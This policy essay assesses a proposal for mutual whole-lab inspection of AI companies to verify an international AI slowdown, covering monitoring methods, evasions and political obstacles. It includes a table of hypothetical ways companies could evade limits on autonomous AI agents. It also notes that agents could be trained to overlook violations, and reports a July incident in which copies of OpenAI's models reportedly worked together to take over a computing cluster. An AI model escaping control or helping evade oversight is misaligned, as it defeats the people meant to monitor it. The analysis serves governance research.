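Under Whole-Lab Inspection, A's inspectors would have read-only access to internal communications, work logs, code repositories and measurements of chip activity at B's leading companies. They could also walk around offices and data centres, examine the hardware and question employees. Choussat and Khoja expect this to be easy to set up because, they write, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of every experiment.

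An inspector might begin the day by sorting the previous day's jobs by how much computation they used. She would open the code for the largest ones, then go and ask the engineers what the jobs were for. Meanwhile, AI systems would search the rest of the records and send her anything suspicious.

Choussat and Khoja give several examples of limits that inspectors could check this way.

| Limit | What inspectors would examine | How a company might evade it |
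|---|---|---|
| No AI research by AI systems working alone | The purpose of the jobs that use the most computation | Divide the work into many small jobs |
| A maximum time that an AI agent may work alone | Logs of each agent's work | Have one agent pass its notes to the next |
| No training runs or releases started by AI | Who approved each one | Have an employee approve everything without reading it |
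| Post-training only for approved purposes, such as safety or medicine | Training data, and how much the model improved | Include general reasoning problems in the medical data |
| Some data centres may only run models, not train them | Hardware and connections | Train at another site |

*The limits are Choussat and Khoja's examples. The evasions are hypothetical.*

This flexibility is the proposal's main advantage. A and B's FLOP cap weakens as algorithms improve. Inspectors would notice this if they could measure how much each round of post-training improved a model. They could also start checking a new limit without waiting for engineers to design a device for it.

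The proposal offers B little protection in return. Choussat and Khoja say inspectors would see what a company's chief security officer sees but have no operator's powers, so they couldn't alter a model or delete a file. They also couldn't stop a banned run, and a large cluster might finish one before the two governments resolved their dispute. Choussat and Khoja set no rules on taking notes or making copies. They accept that their scheme would officially make each country's AI companies transparent to auditors from its rival.

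### Can access replace technology?

Choussat and Khoja argue that if governments accepted the loss of secrecy, people could check the limits now by reading logs and standing beside the machines. Only political will would be missing. This is their reply to sceptics of a slowdown, who argue that governments will refuse any monitoring that reveals secrets, and that the technology for checking chips without revealing secrets isn't secure enough. A state that owns the chips could extract their cryptographic keys or even flip bits with a laser. The sceptics conclude that a slowdown would have to wait for years of research.

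They are right that the technology isn't ready. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers how to stop secret training in data centres that should only run models. Its author would need at least one of three measures to be confident of slowing training substantially: a proof that accounts for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation, memory wipes every few minutes, or repeated checks that leave less than 0.01 percent of capacity for smuggling data out. The author knew of no prototype that achieved any of them.

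Choussat and Khoja's historical comparison is weaker. They point out that American and Russian inspectors spent more than two decades counting warheads by hand at each other's bases. But the treaties let the host cover the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Reading an AI company's code and work logs would reveal much more about how its systems are designed.

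Human inspectors also need a way to tell whether the records are genuine. The logs come from B's computers, and B's government could order a company to show inspectors an edited copy. In the past, faking the daily records of a large laboratory would have taken many people, any of whom might have talked. Now a small team could have AI agents write thousands of plausible messages and experiment reports. Physical access helps, because an inspector can point to a rack and ask which job it is running. But to be sure of the answer, she would need a trustworthy record from the hardware, which the unfinished devices are supposed to provide.

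### Secret sites

Inspectors in B's known companies might notice signs of a secret project, such as a passing mention of an undeclared cluster. But if B's army started a project with its own staff and chips, the companies' records might contain no trace of it.

Choussat and Khoja would deal with this by comparing chip producers' records with the chips in declared projects, backed up by satellite images and electricity data. This should work for new chips, but small errors matter. If B had a million H100s and the records accounted for 99 percent of them, the missing 10,000 would be enough for a banned run every three days. Inspecting the known companies more closely wouldn't reduce that error.

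In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a reader raised the same gap, objecting that inspectors would never see a classified site. The reader added that without inspection it is hard to tell research from ordinary inference, and that national security agencies will resist giving up an advantage in a strategic technology. The reply was that one state wouldn't need to know what another was doing at such a site, because large numbers of chips are hard to hide and refusing to open the site would itself justify sabotage. According to the reply, states already treat uranium enrichment plants in much the same way.

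That approach has two drawbacks. The June 2025 attacks on Iran destroyed equipment, but they also left the IAEA knowing less about what remained. And most powerful states have classified computers that do nothing an AI agreement would ban, which this rule would also make targets.

Choussat and Khoja suggest that if a country refused inspections or later ended them, its rival could still slow it down by poisoning its training data or attacking its chips with malicious software. An inspector who had spent a year reading B's code and network records would be very useful for planning such an attack, and B's security services would know this before they admitted her.

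### Keeping up with thousands of agents

Suppose a company runs 5,000 AI agents around the clock and each takes 500 recorded steps an hour, for a total of 60 million steps a day. A hundred inspectors who each read 2,000 steps a day would cover one step in 300, so AI systems would have to do most of the reading. If the systems wrongly flagged one step in 100,000, each inspector would have six false alarms to check a day, which seems manageable.

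The harder problem is choosing an AI reviewer that both sides trust. Choussat and Khoja suggest using the company's own agents or trusted outside systems. But B could train its company's agents to overlook violations, and if A supplied the reviewer, B's rival would control an AI system that reads everything B's company writes.

If inspectors sort jobs by size, they can examine only the largest. A company with 100,000 H100s has three million chip-days a month, so at most 3,000 of its jobs can use 1,000 chip-days or more. A hundred inspectors could examine 30 each. If the company split a banned run into smaller jobs to stay under that threshold, it would need at least 29 of them, each continuing from the last, and inspectors could look for such chains. This method is good for catching large training runs but poor for catching research, since half of the algorithmic innovations that Barnett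 studied needed no more than eight H100s.

Even a company with full control of its systems can lose track of its AI agents. In the July escape, according to the Institute for Progress, several copies of OpenAI's models worked together and took over one of the company's computing clusters. Inspectors who relied on a company's monitoring systems would miss whatever those systems missed. But they might ask questions that employees with a product deadline would not, and they would have no reason to play down an embarrassing answer.

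### Stolen methods and a lost lead

Choussat and Khoja respond to the worry about theft by arguing that AI companies already leak secrets. Employees change jobs, publish papers and describe breakthroughs on internal message boards. Foreign governments can bribe or threaten insiders and hack company networks. They argue that a country that tried to race ahead would soon lose its methods to its rival anyway, so letting inspectors in wouldn't change much.

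ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. Chinese developers follow by training on American models' answers, copying methods that have already worked and, in some cases, spying. So imitation and leaks have roughly halved the gap. Some of the remaining gap is due to chips. The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 percent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). But if the whole gap were due to better algorithms, and their efficiency tripled each year, a lead of six and a half months would reduce the computation needed for the same result by a factor of 1.8. Inspectors could take much of that advantage home, because they could ask the engineers who wrote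 the code to explain it, whereas spies usually get only fragments.

The leading country would bear most of the loss, which might make China more willing to sign. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Mutual inspection would partly address that objection by giving away some of the American lead, but that is also the best reason to doubt that Washington would agree.

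*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, testified in April at a House hearing entitled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Members of that committee are unlikely to vote for stationing Chinese inspectors at OpenAI. Chinese officials are suspicious too. They have told people to uninstall Anthropic's models because of alleged flaws that let Americans watch users, according to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026).

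The United States could also slow its own companies without a deal. ChinaTalk argues that it would then lose part of its lead but probably not all of it, partly because Chinese developers would have less to copy. American officials could do all the inspecting, so no Chinese official would read American code, although the inspections would reveal nothing about Chinese laboratories.

### Employees and customers

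Choussat and Khoja discuss companies' secrets but not the privacy of the people who appear in the records. For some employees, foreign inspectors would be much more dangerous than an employer's monitoring software. The article mentions that Chinese nationals at American laboratories could face bribery or coercion. Chinese inspectors who could read a laboratory's internal messages might learn which of these employees were in debt, had parents in China or had criticised the government in Beijing.

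Customers' conversations aren't on the list of records inspectors would see, but engineers may copy them into messages and work logs when investigating a fault. MacCarthy reports that many Chinese researchers and company experts use American models through foreign proxies. Inspectors from Beijing could perhaps identify some of these users. An agreement could bar inspectors from seeing customer data, but then a company could hide research among its customers' requests, because an AI agent inventing an algorithm and a chatbot answering a customer both use inference.

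### Checking a few claims instead

Amodo would keep much more private. The parties would agree on a narrow set of claims for outsiders to check, such as that certain chips run models but never train them. Companies would withhold model weights, training and customer data, test questions and unrelated details of their infrastructure. Whole-Lab Inspection would check the same claim by letting an inspector look at almost everything the company did. Some Chinese researchers also favour narrower checks. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong wants scientists to work out independent checks that don't expose weights or trade secrets.

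The weakness of Amodo's approach is that negotiators have to choose the claims in advance. A company could satisfy them all while its agents did something nobody had thought to forbid. A device built to check one claim wouldn't detect this, but an inspector with wide access might. Amodo would add audits, whistleblowers and intelligence to cover some of this gap. Amodo also has an interest in the outcome, since it builds the devices.

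Those devices are at an early stage. Amodo is testing a system that repeats computations on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A government-funded team tries to fool servers run by another company, Lucid Computing, and publishes its results even when a method fails.

Narrow checks on finished models are further along. In August 2026, the auditing group AVERI tested Google's Gemini in a pilot where Google couldn't see the test questions and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the pilot left some things unverified, and AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the process. Google was also cooperating, which a government hiding a banned model would not do.

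### Could broad access be temporary?

Choussat and Khoja present their scheme partly as a way to gain time. They write that inspections could support a slowdown for many years while the two countries developed more sophisticated methods. The Korea Times also calls for slowing down first and verifying afterwards, but without inspectors, each country would have to slow down before it knew whether the other had.

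A and B could end the inspectors' access once better tools were ready, but B couldn't make A's inspectors forget what they had read, so much of the harm to B would occur in the first few months. A stolen method soon loses its value when algorithms improve quickly, so a successful slowdown would keep it valuable for longer.

A's intelligence agencies would also have little reason to give up such a good view of B's companies. An agreement could set a date on which access to code ends unless both sides renew it. But if the tools weren't ready by then, A would have to either lose its evidence or accept whatever B demanded for an extension.

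Dividing the access by how much it reveals would be safer. Foreign inspectors could start with data centres, chip counts and lists of large jobs, and see code only when a particular job needed explaining. They could read it in a secure room like those governments use for classified papers, an idea from *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*. The room's terminals would have a screen and keyboard but no printer or USB port, and could lock automatically if someone behaved oddly. Like the supervised access in the MIRI draft, this would protect model weights and large data sets better than it would protect training methods.

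Each government could also start by sending inspectors into its own companies. Choussat and Khoja think a political shock could make this happen quickly. Kumari reports that Amodei's plan follows a similar order, beginning with outside evaluators inside companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally global coordination. The Institute for Progress wants government and industry to build one fully verifiable data centre and test sites for verification devices.

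Washington and Beijing are still a long way from admitting each other's inspectors. The May 2026 summit in Beijing led to a dialogue on AI, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that only Beijing had announced it as a formal result. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two sides could discuss their general approaches to testing if technical exchanges prove too risky. They could also use the talks to agree on which records inspectors would never open and how a reading room would work. Agreeing on these rules would reveal no code, and both governments would need them if a crisis led them to accept inspectors before the devices were ready.
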